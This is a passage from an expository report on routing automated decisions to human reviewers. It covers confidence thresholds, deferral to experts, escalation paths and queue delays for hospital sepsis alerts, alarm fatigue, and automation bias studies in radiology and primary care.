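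Good ranking is a weaker requirement than calibration. Doku proves when raising a confidence threshold reliably improves accuracy on the cases a system keeps. Raising the threshold removes the least confident of these cases, and average accuracy on the rest can't fall if the removed band was no more accurate than the cases above it. A higher threshold never lowers accuracy if this holds for every band, but some increase in the threshold will lower it if the condition fails for any band. A system can pass this test while all its probabilities are too high. Its ranking is then useful, but a threshold calculated from costs will be in the wrong place.

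Doku checked the condition on 10,000 hospital stays that software had to assign to one of 12 care pathways. Accuracy rose steadily from 23% in the lowest of five confidence bands to 94% in the highest. But the software was right in only 35% of cases overall, so a strict confidence threshold left very few stays to automate. At a threshold of 0.8, it handled 3% of stays alone, with 93% accuracy. At 0.95, it handled 0.9%, with 98.6% accuracy, but that is only about 90 stays, too few to show that errors are rare.

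An average accuracy such as 93% can also hide the cases that matter most for setting a threshold, because it covers every stay above 0.8, including those on which the software was almost certain. Accuracy was only 86% in the band from 0.65 to 0.82. Since the cost rule applies to each case separately, a designer should look at the error rate just above the threshold, where review is most likely to be worthwhile.

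### Confident errors and changing populations

A rule that sends only uncertain cases to a person misses the errors that the software makes with high confidence. Suppose software handles 10,000 cases a month, settles 9,000 of them confidently and gets 1% of those wrong. Reviewers see only the other 1,000 cases, so however good they are, they can't catch those 90 errors. Liu and colleagues report that in some of their tests, many patients received a wrong diagnosis with high confidence.

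Chow's 1970 paper, in Agrawala's collection, shows that if the software's probabilities are exact, an operator can calculate its error rate from the rejection rates at different thresholds, without checking any answers. If the software is overconfident, the same calculation underestimates the error rate, which can make confident errors harder to notice. An operator can find those errors only by comparing the software's answers with the correct ones.

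Confidence scores become less informative when the population changes. Doku found that a score based on the amount of past data works when the main problem is missing data, but not when circumstances have changed. A patient with a long medical record may score as a safe case even if her condition changed last week.

In the test on film ratings, the software held back the predictions with the least past data behind them. Holding back 10% reduced the typical error from 1.027 stars to 1.021, but holding back 25% raised it to 1.035. Recalculating the threshold from recent ratings didn't help. With 15% held back, the typical error averaged 1.032 stars with the updated thresholds and 1.028 with the old ones. A new threshold only moves the cut-off, and the software had ranked the predictions in the wrong order.

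A different confidence score worked better. Doku trained five versions of the model from different random starting points and treated disagreement between them as a sign of uncertainty. Holding back the 25% of predictions with the most disagreement reduced the typical error from 1.024 stars to 1.001, although the improvement was still not perfectly steady. The evidence for this kind of failure comes mainly from one set of film ratings, and Doku ran every test on stored data. It gives a hospital good reason to test its confidence scores on recent patients, but the hospital can't use it to estimate how large the problem will be.

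### When the reviewer changes

The reviewer's error rate can change within a day. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy women in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning, a difference of 11 more false alarms per 100 healthy women. In the formula, if *h* rises from 5% to 10%, the threshold at *L* = 1,000 rises from 5.2% to 10.2%. A routing rule that still uses the 5% figure then sends the reviewer cases that the software would handle better.

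Mou and colleagues built a system that takes into account the time and the expert's recent record. They tested it on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist, whose accuracy followed a pattern of fatigue measured over a working week. The combined system scored 0.837, compared with 0.792 for ordinary learning to defer, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of patients with and without a finding. The researchers had exaggerated the fatigue to make differences between the methods easier to see, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

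In another test, they replayed the answers of three people who had labelled everyday images. Accuracy improved by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the last gain was too small to distinguish from chance. In simulations based on the same people, withholding all information about their recent mistakes lowered accuracy by at most 0.36 points, so most of the benefit came from knowing the usual pattern. A hospital that knows when its readers tire might get much of that benefit from a fixed timetable, without tracking anyone's errors. This would also avoid a danger raised by Mou and colleagues, that employers could use error records to monitor individual workers.

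A system that adapts this way handles more cases itself as the reviewer tires. Mou and colleagues acknowledge that this reduces human oversight if the software is wrong. That may be acceptable for labelling photographs, but for consequential actions it is safer to give the reviewer a break or pass the queue to a rested colleague. The system may also fail to detect that a reviewer has recovered, because it estimates her accuracy only from the cases it sends her.

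### How deferral can import human bias

Learning to defer depends on a record of when the expert was right, and that record may itself consist of human judgments. Suppose a child-protection agency treats its caseworkers' past decisions as the correct answers, and those caseworkers were too quick to suspect poor families. They will appear highly accurate on poor families in the training data, because the same bias shaped both their decisions and the standard for judging them. The system will then send caseworkers more of these cases and preserve the bias. Mou and colleagues similarly warn that the labels in their hate-speech data contain known biases that a deferral system may inherit. The fairness gains in *Predict Responsibly* show that a system can also learn to work around a reviewer's weaknesses, but it needs an independent measure of the truth.

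Deferral can also create new human errors by changing the mix of cases that reviewers see. Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Too Much of the Same*, first testing three deferral methods on chest X-rays, in a dataset where only 3.2% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When the methods deferred 10% of all images, they deferred between 38% and 48% of those with a collapsed lung. A hospital may want reviewers to see more of these rare and serious cases, but their queue no longer resembles the population.

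The researchers then asked 226 members of the public to classify 150 images of galaxies as smooth or not smooth. Some participants saw equal numbers of each type, while others saw 90% of one and 10% of the other. People did worse on whichever type was more common in their set. They correctly identified smooth galaxies 72% of the time when half the images were smooth, but 62% of the time when 90% were. One explanation is that people expected a more even mix and began to doubt themselves after giving the same answer many times in a row. In the uneven sets, longer runs of the same answer made people more likely to be wrong when they switched.

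This is the opposite of findings in airport security and mammography, where trained staff tend to miss rare targets. The galaxy study used untrained people who received no feedback and had little at stake, so we can't use it to predict which way a radiologist's judgment would shift. But it undermines an assumption behind most deferral methods, that a reviewer's error rate is independent of which cases the system sends. If changing the threshold changes the mix of cases, it may also change *h*, and the threshold that looked best on past data may no longer be best. Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling reviewers that the mix may be uneven.

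### Auditing cleared cases at random

The most direct way to find confident errors is to have people review a random sample of the cases that software settled alone. In the example of 9,000 such cases a month with 90 errors, an audit of 300 would find about three. The other 87 would still go through, so the audit's main purpose is to measure the error rate. Finding no errors in 300 cases rules out only error rates above about 1%. An organisation looking for rarer but terrible mistakes therefore needs a much larger sample, or several months of results.

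Auditors can concentrate on the cases where an error would do most harm, provided they correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. If they check one in ten high-stakes cases and one in a hundred of the rest, each error they find counts as ten in the first group and a hundred in the second. DeSalvo and colleagues apply the same correction when their algorithm consults experts on only some of the training cases.

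Audited cases are best mixed into the ordinary queue without labels. Reviewers then can't treat them as already settled, and their queue looks a little more like the population, which may reduce the effect that Pesenti and colleagues found. The audit also provides fresh evidence of how well reviewers do on the kinds of cases the software usually keeps. Without that evidence, the routing rule can't be adjusted when reviewers get better at those cases.

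An audit's reliability depends on how well auditors can establish the correct answer. A second reading of a mammogram may repeat the software's mistake, so auditors need later outcomes as well as another opinion.

### Escalating by consequence

Some actions should go to a person however confident the software is. The formula never defers a case when the software is less likely to be wrong than the reviewer, but it relies on the software's estimate of its own error being accurate and on the reviewer's answer replacing the software's. An organisation can instead require the software and the reviewer to agree before any irreversible action.

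Suppose that, among patients who don't need a dangerous operation, the software wrongly recommends it for 1% and a surgeon deciding alone would wrongly approve it for 5%. If both must agree and their mistakes are independent, only 0.05% of these patients have a needless operation. Adding the surgeon to the software therefore cuts the rate from 1% to 0.05%, even though the surgeon is less accurate than the software. As with two human approvals, the protection shrinks if both tend to make the same mistakes.

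Requiring the software and the clinician to agree means that more warranted actions have to wait, because either can block them. If the software wrongly rejects 1% of needed operations and the surgeon wrongly rejects 5%, about 6% of the patients who need surgery face a delay. Requiring agreement makes sense when holding back is the safer error. When delay is more dangerous, as with a suspected stroke, it is better to let either the software or the clinician start the urgent response.

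Designers should base these rules on facts that don't depend on the software's confidence, such as the type of action, the patient's age or the total change in dose. A rule that a person must review every proposal to remove a child from home works even if the risk score is badly wrong. It fails only if the software misclassifies the action or reaches the same result through steps the rule doesn't cover, as with the small dose increases described earlier.

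### Monitoring for drift

A hospital can detect some changes immediately by tracking the distribution of confidence scores, the share of cases the software defers and how often reviewers overturn its answers. If a new scanner doubles the number of deferred images overnight, staff know something has changed before they know whether accuracy has fallen. But these signals can stay normal while the software makes more errors with high confidence scores, so the hospital also needs the error rate from its random audits, broken down by confidence band.

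Before a confidence threshold is used, Doku recommends checking on held-out data that accuracy rises from each confidence band to the next. In a preliminary test on online advertising, a hand-made score failed this check. Visits in the low band led to a purchase 9.3% of the time, compared with 6.9% for those in the medium band. A model trained on the same information put the bands in the right order. Repeating the check on recent audits would show whether the order still holds.

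The remedy depends on the kind of failure. If the ranking is intact but the probabilities are too high, new thresholds may be enough. If the software has become more accurate on cases where it is less confident than on those where it is more confident, the film ratings suggest that new thresholds won't help, and the organisation should stop relying on the score until it has a better one. That can be difficult, because if software normally settles 90% of cases, suspending it gives reviewers ten times as many to handle.

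## Getting a case to the right person in time

A routing rule can select the right case and still do no good if the case sits unread or reaches someone with no power to act. An organisation also needs an escalation path that specifies who receives a case, how long they have to answer, and what happens if they don't.

### The escalation path

Most of the evidence on how these paths work comes from hospital alerts for sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection in which organs start to fail. Patients do better if they get antibiotics and fluids early. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) describes the path in SCREEN, a trial in five Saudi hospitals.

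The software gives a ward patient one point each for low blood pressure, fast breathing and an altered mental state, and two points within 12 hours trigger an alert. The bedside nurse gets a pop-up with instructions to notify the patient's medical team and record that a physician has received the message. The charge nurse, who runs the ward, gets an audible notice on a mobile device. Any physician who opens the patient's file also gets a pop-up, and is supposed to assess the patient and record whether the signs fit sepsis. Answering "yes" turns off alerts for that patient for 24 hours, and answering "no" does so for 12. If the physician chooses "remind me later" or "I am not from the primary team", the pop-up returns each time a physician opens the file.

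A complete path has nine steps, and each can fail in its own way.

| Step | How it fails | Design answer |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Readings are late or missing, so no alert fires | Alert staff to overdue readings as well as bad ones |
| Summary | The recipient gets a bare score and has to search the file | Send the reason, the latest readings, the proposed action and the deadline |
| Named recipient | Everyone on a shared list assumes someone else will answer | Assign the case to one person on duty who has authority to act |
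| Acknowledgement | The recipient clicks the message away | Ask for a decision, and log opening, answering and acting separately |
| Timer | Each reminder restarts the clock | Count from the trigger, whatever happens afterwards |
| Next recipient | The backup is on the same overloaded team | Choose someone with a separate workload, and check the rota every shift |
| Default on silence | The case closes because nobody objected | Choose the less harmful outcome in advance, and keep the case open |
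| Action | A doctor orders treatment and nobody gives it | Close the case only when treatment has started |
| Record to the source | The answer stays in a phone call or a private note | Write it where the software and the next shift will find it |

The Saudi path does well on the early steps, since a nurse, a charge nurse and a physician can all learn of the same alert, but its later steps are weaker. The workflow that Arabi and colleagues describe has no deadline after which an unanswered alert goes to a more senior doctor. If a physician answers "I am not from the primary team", the software waits for another physician to open the file instead of forwarding the alert to the right team. The 12 hours of silence after a "no" are also risky, because the physician may be right at noon and the patient may still develop sepsis by four. A clear deterioration should therefore end the silence early.

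Managers in the Saudi hospitals receive reports every two weeks on how many alerts staff assessed and how quickly. The reports help them fix the escalation process, but come too late to help any particular patient. The answer in each case also has to get back to the source of the case. Otherwise a sound correction can have no effect, as when an analyst's warning about a military target never reaches the target database.

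### The time budget

The time budget, *T*, is the time between a warning and the last moment at which intervention still works. A path is fast enough only if

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to take effect < *T*.

Suppose a patient needs antibiotics within 60 minutes of an alert. A doctor notices the alert after 20 minutes, takes 10 to examine the patient and 5 to decide, and the pharmacy and nurse need another 30. The patient gets the antibiotics after 65 minutes, which is too late, even though no single step was especially slow. Producing the alert a few seconds sooner wouldn't save enough time, but notifying the pharmacist at the same time as the doctor might, because the pharmacist could prepare the drug during the examination.

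*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a randomised study of 598 patients with sepsis in one emergency department. An alert combined with an automatic notice to a pharmacist cut the median time from arrival to antibiotics from 3.0 hours to 2.3. Patients also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, a median of 24.1 days compared with 22.5. The study can't separate the effect of the notice from that of the alert, because the same patients got both.

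*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research that links each hour of delay in treating sepsis to a 4% increase in mortality. Because there is no single moment at which treatment stops working, a hospital has to choose *T* by deciding how much added risk it will accept. It may need several values. Arabi and colleagues cite a retrospective study of 5,072 patients in which the delays associated with higher mortality were 20 minutes for a lactate test, which shows whether tissues are short of oxygen, and 125 minutes for antibiotics.

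Some of the available time may pass before the software issues a warning. On the Saudi wards, staff recorded vital signs every four hours and consciousness scores every 12 hours. If a patient's blood pressure fell just after a nurse's round, the software could go almost four hours without a new reading, unless someone noticed and measured again. Taking readings more often for patients at risk would save far more time than delivering the alert faster.

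Average warning times can also make an escalation path look safer than it is. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, measured how early a widely used alert came in four American health systems. Among patients it correctly flagged at Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, the median warning came 1.9 hours before they met the sepsis criteria, but a quarter had about 42 minutes or less. A response that takes an hour would be too late for that quarter, even though it would reach the typical patient in time.

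### How a queue uses up the time

Reviewers rarely receive cases one at a time. Suppose ten cases arrive per hour and each takes five minutes to review on average, with random arrivals and review times. A single reviewer would be busy 83% of the time, but a case would take 30 minutes on average from arrival to completion, and only about 39% would be finished within 15 minutes.

The delay builds up when several cases arrive together, because the reviewer has only about ten spare minutes an hour to catch up while new cases keep coming. If *a* cases arrive per hour and a reviewer can complete *c* per hour, the average time from arrival to completion is 1/(*c* − *a*) hours, which grows very quickly as *a* approaches *c*.

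| Cases per hour | Reviewers | Share of time each is busy | Average time to completion | Completed within 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 67% | 15 minutes | 63% |
| 10 | 1 | 83% | 30 minutes | 39% |
| 11 | 1 | 92% | 60 minutes | 22% |
| 10 | 2 | 42% | 6 minutes | 92% |

One extra case an hour doubles the average time, and two fewer cases an hour halve it. Adding a second reviewer instead cuts the original average to about six minutes, five of which are the review itself. Quick answers depend on reviewers having idle time, though a manager who sees two people each busy 42% of the time may be tempted to remove one.

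Sorting the queue helps if the software can tell which cases are urgent. If one case in ten is urgent and the single reviewer always takes those first, urgent cases take about 9.5 minutes on average and the rest about 32. Putting urgent cases first delays the others only slightly because there are so few urgent ones. If the software marks half of all cases as urgent, those still take only about 12 minutes, but the rest take about 48.

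Sending cases to named reviewers can lengthen queues. If each of the two reviewers has a separate list that receives five cases an hour, the average time rises from 6 minutes to 8.6, because one reviewer may be idle while cases wait for the other. A shared queue avoids this delay, and each case can still be assigned to a named person as soon as someone is free.

Real queues are often worse than this one because reviewers take breaks and alerts cluster. Wong and colleagues found that alerts were most frequent immediately after admission, so a unit that admits many patients at once also gets many alerts at once. Demand can also change suddenly. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike in sepsis alerts* describes a surge that came just when staff had little time to spare. Designers should test a path at the busiest hour they expect, since they can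 learn very little about that hour from an average one.

### Referring less when reviewers are busy

Another response to a long queue is to send fewer cases to it. Cost-based deferral rules often treat the cost of a review as fixed, but a case that joins a queue has to wait and delays the cases behind it. In the earlier example, where an error cost 100 units and a review cost 2, the threshold for deferral was a 2% chance of error. Suppose each minute of waiting costs another 0.1 units. With ten cases ahead, the new case waits about 50 minutes, which adds 5 units and raises the threshold to 7%. If other cases will arrive behind this one, the threshold should be higher still.

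Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, derive the full rule for a language model that answers questions with experts in reserve. For each question, the system gets the model's answer and a confidence level, such as the share of 20 generated answers that agree. It then either releases the answer or refers the question to the experts. If *h* is now the model's accuracy at that confidence level and *L* the loss from a wrong answer, the best policy is to refer when

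(1 − *h*)*L* > *M*(*b*), or equivalently *h* < 1 − *M*(*b*)/*L*.

Here *M*(*b*) is the full cost of adding a question to a queue that already holds *b*, including the review and the delay to later questions. As the queue grows, *M*(*b*) rises and the accuracy threshold falls, so the system releases answers it would have referred when the queue was shorter. In the main simulations, a wrong answer cost 1 and a review 0.25. If waiting had no cost, the system would refer answers with less than 75% accuracy. Including that cost kept the threshold at or below about 69%, even when the queue was empty.

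The system also has to estimate the model's accuracy, and it can use only completed reviews to do so because it gets no feedback on the answers it releases. A few lucky results could therefore make a confidence level look reliable. The system would then stop referring answers at that level and get no more reviews to correct its estimate. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by using the lowest plausible accuracy given the completed reviews. The system then refers more questions while it has little evidence, although it still takes the queue into account.

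Learning the accuracies made the most difference on medical exam questions. When all of one model's answers to a question agreed, they were right only 79% of the time. A version that treated agreement as the probability of being right had 20 to 65 times the avoidable loss of the best learning version, measured against an ideal policy that knew the accuracies in advance.

All of these results come from simulations in which the experts were always right and every wrong answer was equally harmful. The rule uses only the confidence level, not the question or the answer, so it can't reserve a place in the queue for a case with unusually grave consequences. When the queue is full, it releases every answer without review. A hospital that applied it to chemotherapy doses would review the fewest on its busiest days. For consequential actions, it is safer to call in more staff when the queue grows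 long, and to let queue length change the threshold only for actions that are easy to reverse.

### What the first large sepsis studies found

Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model calculated a score for each patient every 15 minutes. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared past scores with outcomes in 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 2,552 of them with sepsis. At the alert threshold the study examined, the model flagged 18% of all hospitalisations but missed 67% of those with sepsis. It scored 0.63 at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

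By these figures, the model raised about seven false alarms for each patient it correctly flagged. Many of the correct alerts also added nothing because clinicians were already treating the patient. The model flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics promptly, or one such patient for every 38 hospitalisations with an alert.

One reason may be that Epic built the model to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis, as the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains. The model therefore learned partly from clinicians' own suspicion, and an alert that depends on a doctor's suspicion comes too late to give that doctor extra time. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that the model's measured performance fell from 87% to 53% when researchers used only data from before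 anyone ordered a blood culture.

TREWS, a sepsis alert system from Johns Hopkins, had more encouraging results. After feedback from clinicians, the developers made it wait for a sign of organ dysfunction before alerting, which gives less warning but fewer false alarms. According to *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, it produced 31,591 alerts in 469,419 hospital encounters. Clinicians evaluated 53% of the alerts within an hour, 73% within three hours and 89% eventually. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of those they evaluated.

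A 2022 study by Roy Adams and colleagues covered 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals, all of whom TREWS had flagged before they received antibiotics. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, a later review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower after adjustment among patients whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%.

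Every patient in this comparison had an alert, so it tests prompt confirmation, not whether patients did better with TREWS than they would have without it. Prompt confirmation also wasn't assigned at random. Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals* points out that patients who waited longer may have had a smaller or overwhelmed care team, which could have affected their survival with or without an alert.

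A hypothetical example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose confirming an alert promptly does no good. Quiet wards confirm 90% of alerts on time and 14% of their patients die, while busy wards confirm 50% on time and 20% die. With equal numbers of patients in each, the death rate is about 16% after prompt confirmation and 19% after late confirmation. That gap is almost as large as the one in the study, and adjusting for how ill the patients were would not remove it, because the difference lies in the wards. The bias could also go the other way if clinicians respond fastest to the sickest patients. Adams and his colleagues tried to account for as many factors as they could and described the result as an association.

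### Later trials

SCREEN came closer to a fair test because it randomised the order in which wards switched on the alerts. All 45 wards began with the alerts hidden, and another five switched them on every few months. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises medical trials, summarises the full results, published in 2025. Among 60,055 patients, 3.2% of those on wards with visible alerts died in hospital within 90 days, compared with 3.1% of the others. After adjustment for time and differences between wards, however, the risk of death was 15% lower with alerts.

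The adjustment matters so much because more wards had alerts in the later months of the trial, when the pandemic had changed who was in hospital. Almost 12% of patients on wards with alerts had COVID-19 at admission, compared with about 5% on the others. The unadjusted comparison could therefore hide a real benefit. But because the benefit appears only after adjustment, the finding depends on the statistical model being right and deserves less confidence than the same finding from a trial that randomised individual patients.

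Treatment did change. Among flagged patients, 14.4% received intravenous fluids within 12 hours, compared with 6.8% of similar patients whose alerts stayed hidden, and 14.2% had a lactate test, compared with 10.3%. Those changes seem modest for a 15% fall in deaths. There were also signs of harm. On wards with alerts, more patients started kidney replacement therapy, more had emergency calls for a cardiac or respiratory arrest, and more caught *Clostridioides difficile*, a gut infection that antibiotics can trigger.

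SCREEN is also better evidence about escalation than about AI, since its trigger was a three-item checklist. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* also describes a cluster-randomised trial of a machine-learning alert in Thailand, which found smaller changes in timing. The share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell only from 50 minutes to 46. Staff there were already fast, so the alert could save little time.

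A British study from 2025, *Digital innovation in healthcare*, used records of 718,000 patients to compare hospital groups before and after they introduced sepsis screening. Mortality fell in every group, but after the researchers allowed for existing trends, the improvement was significant in only two of the three groups that had introduced a screening tool. Many other studies don't measure what happens to patients once an alert is in use. Only three of the 11 studies of machine-learning alerts in *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* did.

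### Alarm fatigue

Staff who receive many unimportant alerts may respond to later ones slowly or not at all, a tendency known as alarm fatigue. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that, in 2023, staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts from Epic's sepsis model. In SCREEN, nurses acknowledged alerts for 73% of flagged patients and physicians for 72%. Clinicians using TREWS evaluated 89% of alerts but declined to confirm sepsis in about six out of ten of those.

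TREWS alerts were right far more often than those of Epic's first model, which may explain why staff responded to them more. But the hospitals also differed in training, staffing and how they delivered the alerts, and the commentary attributes the 13% partly to the burden on staff. Acknowledgement is also an imperfect measure of response. A doctor who is already treating the patient may ignore the pop-up, and one who clicks on it may do nothing else. In SCREEN, staff acknowledged most alerts, yet only about one flagged patient in seven had a lactate test within 12 hours.

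In 2022 Epic released a second version of its model, which hospitals can train on their own records. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used it, although more than 100 organisations still had the original. Wong and colleagues tested the second version on 227,091 hospital encounters and found it better than the first at all four health systems. They set the threshold at each health system so that the model caught 60% of patients with sepsis. The table shows roughly what their results mean for 10,000 patients.

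| Health system | Patients with sepsis | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetroHealth | 180 | 108 | 72 | 390 |
| Emory Healthcare | 350 | 210 | 140 | 580 |
| University of Michigan | 410 | 246 | 164 | 1,630 |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 640 | 384 | 256 | 1,120 |

At MetroHealth in Cleveland, the model correctly gave no alert for 96% of patients without sepsis, but about four in five of the patients it flagged didn't have it. There were about 55 patients without sepsis for every one with it, so even a small error rate among them produced more false alerts than true ones. Oregon had almost three times as many false alarms as MetroHealth, but a slightly larger share of its alerts were correct because sepsis was more common there.

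These counts include each patient only once, but nurses and doctors may get several alerts about the same patient. Wong and colleagues estimate that staff would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours, or 4 to 8 to catch one over a whole hospital stay. The scores may therefore be more useful for putting patients on a watchlist than for interrupting a doctor with every alert.

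Lowering the alert threshold catches more patients but produces more false alarms. Suppose MetroHealth lowered it enough to catch 80% of sepsis cases, and the share of patients without sepsis who correctly triggered no alert fell from 96% to 88%. The model would catch 36 more patients per 10,000 and produce almost 800 more false alarms, about 22 for each extra patient caught. Because the model would catch a third more cases, the change would help only if the share of alerts that staff answer fell by less than a quarter. If staff answered 73% of alerts before, they would still have to answer more than 55%.

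Hospitals can reduce the alert burden without changing the threshold. Wong and colleagues calculated that silencing repeat alerts for eight hours would greatly reduce their number, but the remaining alerts would be no more accurate, and a patient might get worse while alerts are silenced. They also suggest having a bedside nurse check flagged patients first. This could spare doctors many false alarms, but it uses some of the available time and creates another queue. Each hospital also has to set its own threshold. Catching 60% of cases required a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss many more patients if it used Emory's threshold.

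More elaborate escalation triggers could add to reviewers' workload. *AI-Instigated Human Oversight* (Roy, 2026) proposes clinical software that checks itself for uncertainty, clinical context, ethical problems and governance, and escalates to a person when any of these four layers detects a problem. The design might catch failures that a confidence score misses, but it is still a concept and has not been tested in clinics. If each layer independently flagged 2% of sound cases by mistake, together they would flag almost 8%. Before adding the layers, a hospital would need to know whether its staff could handle that many extra cases in time.

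## When a human review catches errors, and when it does not

Even when a case reaches a reviewer in time, the review fails if the reviewer accepts the machine's mistake. The four conditions introduced earlier (knowledge, time, authority and a practical ability to intervene) address this risk. According to Duke Health, van de Sande and his co-authors want hospitals to provide for these conditions from a system's procurement to its decommissioning, instead of relying on individual vigilance.

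An organisation can easily meet all four conditions on paper. *Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) argues that human oversight in healthcare is more symbolic reassurance than protection, partly because clinicians' working conditions leave them no room to question the software. *From Human Oversight to Human-in-the-Loop* (Sharma, Sharma and Sharma, 2026) reviews the main rules and guidance and concludes that ways of measuring whether oversight works are still immature. An organisation therefore has to turn each condition into something an auditor can observe, as in the following examples.

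| Condition | What an auditor can observe | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Whether reviewers can pick out the kinds of cases the system often gets wrong | They know its average accuracy but not where it fails |
| Time | Minutes spent on each case, compared with the length of a careful check | Decisions come faster than anyone could read the file |
| Authority | What happens to reviewers who disagree with the system | Accepting takes one click, and rejecting takes a form and a call to a manager |
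| Ability to intervene | The share of rejections in a drill that stop the action in time | The log shows a rejection, but the action went ahead |

*The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, advises that the people overseeing a system need both the authority and the technical means to adapt it or switch it off. For example, a nurse may be allowed to stop an infusion pump's automatic dosing but not know which menu to use.

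A reviewer can satisfy all four conditions and still miss errors, so the organisation also needs to know how many she catches.

### Errors caught and errors let through

Suppose software makes 1,000 proposals, of which 20 are wrong. A reviewer who catches 90% of the errors stops 18 and lets 2 through. If the software's influence lowers her catch rate to 50%, she lets 10 through. She will also block some correct proposals. If she blocks 3% of the 980 correct ones, she stops about 29, more than the 18 wrong ones she stops even at the 90% catch rate.

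Leaving aside her time, preventing 18 errors justifies 29 wrongful blocks only if an error does more than about 1.6 times as much harm as a wrongful block. At a 50% catch rate, it must do more than about 2.9 times as much. Errors in chemotherapy doses easily exceed both thresholds, but errors in many routine proposals would not.

If the system errs in 2% of cases and reviewers working alone miss 10% of errors, only 0.2% of cases should end badly, provided the two sets of mistakes are independent. The same condition applies to two human approvals. But the system and the reviewer can both fail on the same hard cases, and seeing the system's answer also changes what the reviewer looks at and believes.

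*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports a Spanish experiment that separates these two effects. Thirteen family doctors conducted 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant produced diagnoses in every consultation, but the doctors saw them in only some. When the assistant was wrong, doctors put a matching diagnosis first 56% of the time if they could see its suggestion and 39% of the time if they couldn't.

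Much of the overlap therefore existed without any influence from the software. Seeing the suggestion may have added the further 17 points, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers also chose difficult cases, which probably increased the overlap, and the study lists the assistant's manufacturer among its affiliations. Overall, the assistant helped doctors, who included the right diagnosis among their top three 75% of the time with it and 62% without it.

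### Automation bias in experiments

Research on automation bias began in aviation, long before current AI. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who attributed over-reliance on automation in aviation, medicine and the military to how people direct their limited attention. An operator who expects the machine to be right directs her attention elsewhere. She may then act on a wrong recommendation (an error of commission) or fail to act because no alert came (an error of omission).

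Doctors made errors of commission with much simpler machines. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labelled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the label in a quarter of cases, and in 10% patients were given drugs they did not need.

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues tested 27 radiologists on 50 mammograms for *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). Each image came with a suggested rating on BI-RADS, the standard scale of suspicion for breast images. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

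| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these images wrong. The size of the drop is less certain because, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging notes, the researchers did not test the radiologists without AI. The right and wrong suggestions also came with different mammograms, so harder images could account for part of the difference. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, adds that the readings had no consequences for patients and that clinical systems err far less often than 12 times in 40.

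In a later study that Sánchez also describes, ten readers from Britain's National Health Service each examined 60 mammograms with and without AI prompts. Of the cancers that the software failed to mark, the median reader found 71% when working alone and 39% with the software. Eye-tracking showed that readers looked at these cancers less often and for less time when using the software, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The study is small and deliberately included many software errors. If the effect holds in practice, it is especially serious for triage, because a reviewer who relaxes when the software finds nothing is least alert to what it missed.

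People also defer to other people. Sánchez reports an experiment in which the same bad advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from AI or a human expert. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, second radiologists had about twice the odds of overturning a wrong first opinion when it came from AI rather than a colleague. Replacing a human first reader with software doesn't necessarily make the second reader less critical.

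The strongest counter-evidence comes from a randomised trial in lung pathology. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports that the model was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and that a pathologist did worse by adopting its error in only 12 of them. The 12 exclude mistakes the pathologist would have made anyway, so pathologists did not necessarily catch the other 108 errors. But the result suggests that specialists can resist bad advice when they can check it against the slide.

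Wrong AI advice often lowers performance. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a scoping review, found 13 studies that analysed correct and incorrect advice separately. Experts and people with more confidence in their own judgment were less likely to follow the wrong advice.

### Explanations and citations

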